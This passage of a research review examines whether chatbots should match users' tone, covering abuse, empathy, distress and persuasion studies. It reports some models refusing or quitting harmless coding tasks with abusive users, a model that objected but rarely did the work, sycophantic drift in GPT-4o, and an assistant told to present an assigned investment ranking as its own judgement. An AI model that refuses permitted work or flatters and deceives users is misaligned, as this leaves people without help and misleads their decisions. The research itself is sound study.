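Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts struggled to keep a conversation going when the bot didn't help. This explanation supports contrast only for introverts. Average satisfaction was 3.60 out of 5 for the outgoing version and 3.37 for the reserved one, a difference that just missed significance. Satisfaction with the reserved version rose by 0.24 for each extra point of user extraversion on a five-point scale, if the reported coefficient is a regression slope, as its wide margin of error suggests. A user would then have to be about one point more extraverted than average to like the two versions equally. For most people, the outgoing version was at least as good a choice, whether or not it matched their personality. It may also have scored higher because users are probably used to outgoing assistants.

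The early findings may also conflict because Nass and colleagues varied dominance, while the later studies varied extraversion, which combines dominance with warmth. Ruijten also found that people preferred a system with a similar level of dominance. Complementarity theory can't explain this pattern, because it predicts that people prefer contrast in dominance. The difference in traits also doesn't explain Nass and Lee's experiment, where the voices varied in extraversion and people still preferred similar ones.

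Chance probably explains part of the conflict. The 1995 and 2006 experiments each had about 12 people per group, and significant effects in studies that small tend to be overestimates. In the 2026 experiment, the effect of matching personalities on satisfaction was close to zero once the researchers took opinions into account.

Opinions mattered more. People were more satisfied with GPT-5, and found it warmer, more competent and more trustworthy, when it shared their view of the topic. A developer who tried out many personalities and kept the one users liked best could therefore end up selecting for agreement. None of the machines in these experiments adapted its personality to the user, so the experiments can show which fixed personality suits which users, but not whether a bot should adapt.

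### Answering abuse

Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) compared three ways for an agent to respond to a user's abuse. They assigned each participant a type of abuse and had them talk to an empathetic agent, one that avoided the subject and one that retaliated. People felt less angry and more guilty after talking to the empathetic agent, and rated it the most capable. They rated the avoiding agent the least appropriate and least competent, although commercial assistants at the time mostly relied on avoidance. Opinions of the retaliating agent were mixed.

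An agent that hits back at an abusive user is reciprocating. An agent that responds with empathy is compensating if it is warmer to that user than to a polite one. Avoidance is closest to maintenance, although "I'd rather not talk about that" may be colder than the agent's usual manner. The experiment therefore supports compensation, but the participants were abusive because the researchers asked them to be, and someone can feel guilty and still be abusive again.

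*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) describes a field experiment with real users of a chatbot on Amazon's Alexa. When someone said something offensive, the chatbot chose a type of reply and kept to it for the rest of the conversation. The researchers counted how many conversations contained another offensive remark.

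| Type of reply | Example | Offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95.2% |
| Avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 91.8% |
| Objection and a new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then a question about music | 47.1% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | "I'd rather not talk about that", then a question about music | 46.6% |
| Empathy and a new topic | "Sorry to disappoint", then a question about music | 43.2% |

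Offering a new topic halved the rate of repeat offences. Adding empathy lowered it by only another 3.5 percentage points, and that difference was significant only before correcting for the number of comparisons. The bot never used empathy without a new topic, so the experiment can't show whether empathy works by itself. It also didn't test reciprocity, because the bot objected without insulting anyone, which is closer to setting a boundary than to retaliating.

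More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, and the empathetic reply apologised for not being able to join in, which is very different from sympathising with someone whose flight has been cancelled. Li and colleagues also worry that users may conclude such remarks are acceptable if a bot moves on without objecting, particularly if it has a female voice. In a crowd-rating study by Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), polite refusal scored well with everyone, while ratings of some other replies depended on the rater's age and how severe the abuse was.

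### Staying calm and doing the work

A chatbot can stay calm with an abusive user and still be useless. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, each in 48 five-turn conversations about harmless tasks such as fixing code. The scripted user began politely, became frustrated, and was persistently abusive by the fifth turn.

Four models sometimes announced that they were stopping and offered no way to resume. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 24 of its 48 final replies and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Claude Fable 5 never did, and always said that it was still available. It objected to the user's behaviour in 47 final replies and did some work related to the task in only seven, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5. The researchers supplied no system prompt, so Anthropic's instructions for its own apps, including the rules on abusive users, didn't apply.

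Models rarely ended a conversation when the user was frustrated but didn't insult them. On the tasks common to both conditions, they stopped for good in 1 of 64 conversations with a frustrated user and 11 of 96 with an abusive one. The frustrated and abusive users' wording also differed in other ways, so the insults may not explain the whole gap.

Guey and colleagues did not record whether replies were empathetic or calming, and no real users took part. Their results still show why the right tone is not enough when a user is angry. Someone who is swearing because their code won't run mainly wants it to run, and a gracious reply that doesn't fix it could make them angrier.

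### When sympathy makes a customer angrier

Empathetic chatbot replies can worsen customers' reactions after a service failure, according to three experiments described in the University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026). Dezhi Yin, one of the researchers, said that empathy from a chatbot can feel intrusive and undermine trust. The university gives the example "I share your frustration", which can calm a customer when a human employee says it.

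Other research is more favourable. Agnihotri and Bhattacharya (2024) found that empathy made service bots seem more trustworthy and customers more willing to forgive a failure. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which people wrote about something at work that had made them angry, then discussed it with a bot. Some believed the bot was a human expert called Emily Carter. Everyone was less angry afterwards, and according to the article, bots that begin with empathy could help reduce anger at work. But anger tends to fade with time, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the bot helped.

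These results could all be right. A bot that discusses a customer's bad boss had no part in the problem, whereas a shop's bot represents the company that lost the parcel. The wording may matter too. A bot that says "I share your frustration" is matching the customer by claiming to feel the same emotion. This may seem insincere to a customer who doesn't believe a program can be frustrated. A bot that says "It's three days late, and you've had to chase us twice" acknowledges the problem without claiming to feel anything. An experiment could compare the two sentences, each followed by the same refund.

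People also disagree about how an agent should respond to upset users. When Ma, Zhang and colleagues asked people to write an agent's replies to angry, sad and frightened users, their replies varied with gender. Most of the men used a neutral tone and focused on clarifying the problem or getting on with the task.

### Users in despair

A chatbot can harm a despairing user by matching their mood. If it sounds as hopeless as the user, it may seem to confirm that the situation is hopeless. Anthropic's rule against amplifying painful emotions reflects this worry, as does OpenAI's admission that its withdrawn GPT-4o update reinforced negative feelings. Both are companies' judgements about their own products, not results from controlled trials.

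Cheerfulness has a different problem. It can sound as though the bot hasn't listened. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) asks readers to imagine telling a bot about a missing package and hearing that it would be "delighted" to help. If "delighted" grates there, it would probably be much worse after a death in the family.

Many therapists take a third approach and name the feeling without taking it on. The psychologist Carl Rogers wrote in 1957 that a therapist should sense a client's fear or anger as if it were the therapist's own, but without ever losing the "as if". The virtual counsellor that Gomez and colleagues tested earned higher ratings for empathy by doing something similar, but those ratings don't show that a distressed person would feel better.

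Suppose a user writes, "3rd rejection this week. whats the point of even trying anymore". A matching reply might be "ugh, three in a week. yeah, whats even the point". It copies the lower case, the missing apostrophe and the hopelessness, and it also agrees that trying is pointless. An offsetting reply might be "Don't give up! Every no brings you closer to a yes!" It avoids agreeing, but it treats three rejections as good news.

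A mixed reply might be "Three in one week is brutal. No wonder you're worn out. Is it the job hunt that feels pointless, or everything?" It is short and plain, like the user's message, and it names the feeling without agreeing that there is no point. The question at the end is the most important part, because "what's the point" could be a complaint about employers or a sign of suicidal thoughts. The other two replies wouldn't help the chatbot find out which. People often respond to sadness this way, asking a question before expressing any emotion of their own.

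The mixed reply is hard to place on a single scale of tone because it is less cheerful than the bot's usual manner, and so closer to the user's mood, but probably warmer. A model told to "offset distress" could produce this reply if it took the instruction to be about warmth, or the one with the exclamation marks if it took the instruction to be about cheerfulness.

### Users with good news

Matching seems safer when the user is happy. Someone who writes "I GOT THE JOB!!!" would probably find "Congratulations. What is your start date?" flat. But there is little direct evidence for this. LikeBench gives its highest marks to a bot that mirrors a user's joy, so a high score isn't evidence that users prefer mirroring.

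Excitement can also come with a bad decision. If a user writes "I QUIT!!! putting all my savings into my cousins app", a bot that matches the capital letters and exclamation marks will seem to approve of the investment. It could instead congratulate the user on leaving a job they hated, then ask how long they could manage without the money. Some users would enjoy that reply less than approval, since people in the 2026 experiment gave higher ratings to a bot that agreed with them.

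### A rule for developers

The experiments support parts of a rule that a developer might draw from all this, that a chatbot should match a user's warmth but offset hostility and distress. The reasons, though, mostly have little to do with matching.

The evidence about warmth is evidence for friendliness, not for matching, because neither the embassy guide nor the outgoing GPT-5 became warmer as its user did. None of these studies compared a bot that matches its user's warmth with one that is equally warm to everyone.

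When users are hostile, the laboratory results favour an empathetic reply, but the field experiment found only a small benefit from empathy, and the South Florida research suggests that it can do harm. Support for the advice not to hit back is limited, because only Chin and colleagues tested a real counterattack, and it received mixed ratings. There is better evidence for changing the subject, at least when the abuse doesn't arise from a task.

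The advice about distress rests mainly on clinical judgement. Researchers would struggle to test it because they can't ethically give despairing people a bot they expect to make things worse. They could start with milder disappointments, such as a failed driving test, and vary warmth and cheerfulness separately. If people preferred warm, sober replies when upset and warm, cheerful ones otherwise, that would be good evidence that a bot should adjust its tone to its user.

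## Does matching make a chatbot more persuasive?

People can enjoy talking to a chatbot and still ignore its advice, so the findings on rapport and satisfaction don't show whether matching makes a chatbot more persuasive. Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people for an opinion or decision before and after a conversation and checking how far it moved towards the position the chatbot argued for.

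### Liking, ease and status

Suppose a user writes "nah flu jabs are a waste of time" to a health service's chatbot. The chatbot could match the user's style and answer "nah they're worth it, one jab beats a week in bed", or it could make the same argument formally: "Vaccination is advisable, as it can prevent a week of illness."

A reply that matches the user's tone and style could be more persuasive for two reasons. People tend to like others who resemble them, and may take advice more readily from someone they like. Familiar language is also easier to process, and an argument may seem stronger when it takes less effort to follow.

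But matching could also make a chatbot less persuasive. Lower-status speakers usually do more of the adjusting, so a speaker who picks up someone else's style may seem like a follower, and people may give their opinion less weight.

*Mimicry Is Presidential* (Romero, Swaab and colleagues, 2015) tested these competing predictions on transcripts of negotiations and American presidential debates. The 26 debates spanned 36 years of campaigns, starting with Jimmy Carter against Gerald Ford, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *debates linguistic trick boosts poll numbers*. Candidates who matched their opponent's use of function words more closely did better in later polls. In the negotiations, observers also thought better of speakers who matched. Both results count against the idea that matching makes a speaker look weak.

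However, the polls measured the reactions of voters, not of the opponent whose style the candidate had matched. In a private chat, the person the chatbot matches is also the person it may persuade. The debate result is more relevant when someone calls a chatbot into a public argument on social media and other people read the exchange. The result is also a correlation from a small number of debates, and a candidate who listens well may both match the opponent and give better answers.

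*Why Are You Arguing With Me?* (McMahon, 2026) cites two studies closer to the chatbot's situation. In 1993, Aune and Kikuchi found that people agreed more with a persuasive message when its language was more like their own. In 2008, Taylor and Thomas found that hostage negotiations went better when the two sides matched each other's style more. But a hostage-taker who is ready to give up may also start talking more like the negotiator, so the matching may not have caused the success.

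### More persuasive but less likeable

*The similarity-attraction paradigm in persuasive technology* (Ruijten, 2021) found that people were not more easily persuaded by a system they liked more, contrary to the liking explanation. People in the online study received automated persuasive messages in either a dominant or a submissive style. The dominant system persuaded them more, but they liked it less. They also rated a system more favourably when its style resembled their own personality, but it was no more persuasive.

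A chatbot that deferred to a submissive user might therefore be pleasant to talk to but a poor adviser. Ruijten's result fits the idea that status matters. However, the system didn't adjust its style during a conversation, so people couldn't see it as following their lead.

### Complaints written with AI

The title of an early study of language models, Shin and Kim's *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (2023), suggests that it offers evidence on matching. Shin and Kim ran an AI detector on more than 820,000 complaints about financial companies. Probable AI use rose sharply soon after ChatGPT's release, and complaints probably written with AI were more likely to win some form of relief. Early ChatGPT users may also have had stronger cases or been better at complaining, but Shin and Kim's later experiments supported the idea that AI made the writing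 more persuasive.

In this study, "alignment" means that AI improves many features of a text at once, so that it appeals to readers with different tastes. A complaint that becomes both clearer and more polite may please one reader who values clarity and another who values manners. The AI doesn't need to know how either of them writes. The study therefore concerns a customer using AI to persuade a company, and doesn't test a chatbot that matches the person it is talking to.

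### Advice about three companies

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, separated how a chatbot talks from how it uses facts about the user. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in shares and asked them to rank three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. Each person then discussed the companies with an assistant running on GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. No order was correct, and the first rankings included all six possible orders.

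The researchers gave the assistant a ranking to defend, whatever the user thought, and told it to present the ranking as its own judgement. It followed the same six steps with everyone, from announcing its ranking to a final summary, and used the same evidence. There were four groups of 60:

| | Plain style | Style fitted to the user's personality |
|---|---|---|
| **No personal details** | 60 people | 60 people |
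| **Arguments tied to the user's life** | 60 people | 60 people |

The researchers created the fitted style by turning each person's answers to a personality questionnaire into instructions on things like reply length, tone and hedging. For a very outgoing person, for example, they told the assistant to be talkative and use exclamation marks. People who didn't get the fitted style received plain statements in a flat tone.

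For the personalised arguments, the assistant received the user's age group, occupation, income, household, location and values, among other things. It had to connect every reply to at least one fact about the user's life. It might tell someone who valued security, "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

The researchers measured persuasion by how far users moved their ranking of the companies towards the assistant's. They calculated the distance between the two rankings by adding up how many places apart they put each company, which could total at most 4. For example, if the assistant's order was A, B, C and the user's was B, A, C, then A and B were each one place out, giving a distance of 2. A user who switched to A, B, C would have moved 2 points towards the assistant.

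The table compares the 120 people who received each kind of personalisation with the 120 who didn't. An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Plain style | Fitted style | No personal details | Personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2%* |
| Average change in ranking (0 to 4) | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.02 | 1.72* |
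| Movement towards the assistant's ranking | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48* |
| Felt influenced (1 to 7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20* |
| Thought the assistant's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 4.08 | 4.11 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Trust in its competence (0 to 7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |

Personal details moved people's rankings towards the assistant's, but fitting its style to their personality didn't. More people changed their ranking when the style was fitted, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction. The extra changes also brought people no closer to the assistant's ranking on average, so they weren't persuasion.

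The fitted style also did not make people like the assistant more, which would have been the first step in the liking explanation. It did not affect their trust, their opinion of the assistant's intelligence or their willingness to use it again. An analysis the researchers added afterwards suggested that any effects of style on these ratings were smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

Personal details didn't improve those ratings either, although people who received the tailored arguments knew they were tailored and felt more influenced. Their rankings still changed, so a company that judged its chatbot only by users' ratings could miss an effect on their decisions.

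However, the rankings may exaggerate how much the personal details changed people's views, because a small change in how people rate two companies can reverse their order. People also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, on a scale from 0 to 100. During the conversation, the assistant's first choice gained about 27 points relative to its last choice, whether or not the assistant used personal details. The arguments common to both versions could therefore shift ratings this much without any personalisation.

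### How much this says about matching

The assistant's style in this experiment was based on each user's questionnaire answers, not on their messages. An outgoing person who typed "which is safest" without a question mark would still have got exclamation marks. The instructions set one style to suit each user, and didn't tell the assistant to become more casual or formal when the user did.

The comparison was also uneven, because people noticed the personal details more than the matched style. On a seven-point scale, matching their style raised their sense that the assistant talked like them, or had adapted to how they talk, from 4.72 to 5.23. Using personal details raised their sense that it had tailored its advice from 3.39 to 5.57, an increase about four times as large. The style increase may have been smaller partly because a flat tone already matched reserved people fairly well.

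The study isn't precise enough to rule out a modest effect of style. Judging from the averages and how much people varied, style could have changed movement towards the assistant's ranking by anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.4 points. For comparison, the effect of personal details was 0.5 points. Participants also had no money at stake, and the conversation lasted ten minutes at most, which is little time to build rapport.

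Other experiments have also found that people's opinion of a chatbot is a poor guide to its influence. Rahman and colleagues cite one by Genç and colleagues in which a chatbot's personality affected how trustworthy and competent people thought it was, but didn't reliably change how much they gave to charity. They also cite the experiment in which 1,000 people in the UK talked to an outgoing or reserved GPT-5. People thought the model was most persuasive when it shared their opinion, but their opinions changed least in those cases, partly because a bot that already agrees with someone has little left to persuade them of.

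### A matching debater and a contrasting one

McMahon's study, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, based the chatbot's style on the user's own words. Twenty people, mostly students and other acquaintances, each had six short debates on statements such as "21 should be the legal driving age worldwide". Three were with a bot called Star, which was meant to match the user's language, and three were with a bot called Sun, which was meant to sound different. Both ran on GPT-4o mini and argued against whatever the user said.

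| | Matching bot | Contrasting bot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the bot's position (points out of 100) | 5.7 | 7.2 | .970 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.08 | 2.79 | .218 |
| "I understood the system's arguments" (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.16 | .028 |
| "The conversations were mentally demanding" (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.74 | .032 |

The contrasting bot moved opinions more on average, and people trusted the matching bot more, but neither difference was significant. The test for persuasion ranks people by how much their scores for the two bots differed, then adds up the ranks in favor of each bot. If neither bot had an advantage, each total would be about 105. The smaller total was 104, so there was almost no sign of a difference. The contrasting bot's higher average came from a few people whose opinions moved a long way. Five people's opinions moved, on average, away from the contrasting bot's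 position, compared with one person's for the matching bot.

The ratings for understanding and effort fit the idea that familiar language is easier to process, but they don't support the further claim that easier arguments are more convincing. They are also weak evidence, because McMahon asked ten such questions and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for that number.

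The bots differed in their arguments as well as their style. To help the contrasting bot sound natural, McMahon let it act as an analyst who relied on facts or as a policy adviser who discussed effects on society. Any advantage it had could have come from those arguments. The matching bot had to reuse the user's words, which left it less room to say anything new. One participant wrote that it "just repeated the same structure and arguments".

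The two bots were also closer in style than McMahon intended. The prompts specified language style matching (LSM) scores of 0.80 and 0.25, but the actual averages were 0.58 and 0.52. The bots differed much more in how much they repeated the user's words. Because the experiment had only 20 participants and mixed style with content, the results can't establish that contrast persuades better or that matching earns trust. The thesis is more useful as a first attempt at an experiment that others could run with several hundred people.

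### When the chatbot gives way

A chatbot meant to change a user's mind may drift towards the user's opinion instead. For *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans and gave each one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which was instructed to oppose them. GPT-4o also had personal information about half of these debaters, such as their age, occupation and opinions.

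Everyone rated their agreement before and after debating. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate its own agreement after each debate. The table shows the average change on a five-point scale, counting movement in either direction.

| Group | Change in the person's rating | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Read an opposing statement | 0.75 | None |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
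| Debated the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Debating the chatbot changed people's ratings only slightly more than reading a statement did, and the differences were not significant. The model's rating changed by more than a full point, usually towards neutral rather than all the way to the user's side.

The drift may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4o rated its agreement only after the debate, and the researchers inferred its starting position from its instructions. If its rating before the debate would have been less extreme than they assumed, some of the apparent change didn't happen during the conversation. But the transcripts show some real concessions. When one participant described a school requirement that had led to a love of volunteering, the chatbot replied, "Your story shows how a requirement can spark a passion for volunteering".

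Jiang and colleagues measured the model's opinions, not its style, so their study doesn't show that it matched how people wrote. But it does show how an accommodating chatbot could become less persuasive. If instructions to match the user's tone also made it concede more, it would argue less for its own side. This is a reasonable worry, because Rahman and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, but none of these persuasion experiments tested whether this happens.

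### Style compared with facts

Chatbots can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first two, AI models and people tried to persuade members of the British public on policy issues. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including world champions, and many of them tried again after studying how the AI had beaten them.

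The researchers also tested an AI that had to keep its messages about as short as a debater's and take as long to write them. The table shows how far each persuader moved opinions on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

| Persuader | Words per message | Movement in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 294 | About 14 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | About 10 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | About 10 points |

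These effects are much larger than those in the GPT-4o debates, probably in part because the comparison groups differed. Jiang and colleagues compared a debate with reading an opposing argument, which can itself change minds, while Hackenburg and colleagues used a chat with no argument as the comparison.

The limit removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. It also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so making more claims may make a persuader more persuasive even if some are false.

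This is strong evidence that facts matter, or at least claims that sound factual, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the limit made the AI slower and briefer as well as less informative. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them also fell, by about 6 or 7 points, so a loss of rapport could explain a little of the difference.

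Two other findings suggest that rapport and style were less important. Human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than people did, but adjusting for these differences didn't reduce its advantage.

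Earlier large studies suggest the same. Rahman and colleagues found that relevant evidence was central to persuasion, and that a model's instructions and extra training made more difference than personalisation did. Personalisation there meant using information about the person, not copying their writing style. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test style matching either.

So no study has yet directly compared the effects of style and facts. The investment experiment compared style with content, but it varied the content only by tying the same evidence to the user's life. Fitting the style to the user changed how far users moved towards the assistant's ranking by about −0.02 standard deviations, and using personal details changed it by about 0.3. The nearest figure for facts is the four points out of 100 that the AI lost when it had to write shorter, slower messages. Researchers could get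 a cleaner answer by having a chatbot present either three or twelve facts, in either the user's style or its own.

Experiments on matching would need to separate reply length from other parts of style. McMahon's participants wrote about 36 words per message. A chatbot that matched their length would have to write even less than the limited AI did, leaving little room for evidence. If it matched only their vocabulary and formality, it could still give them all twelve facts.
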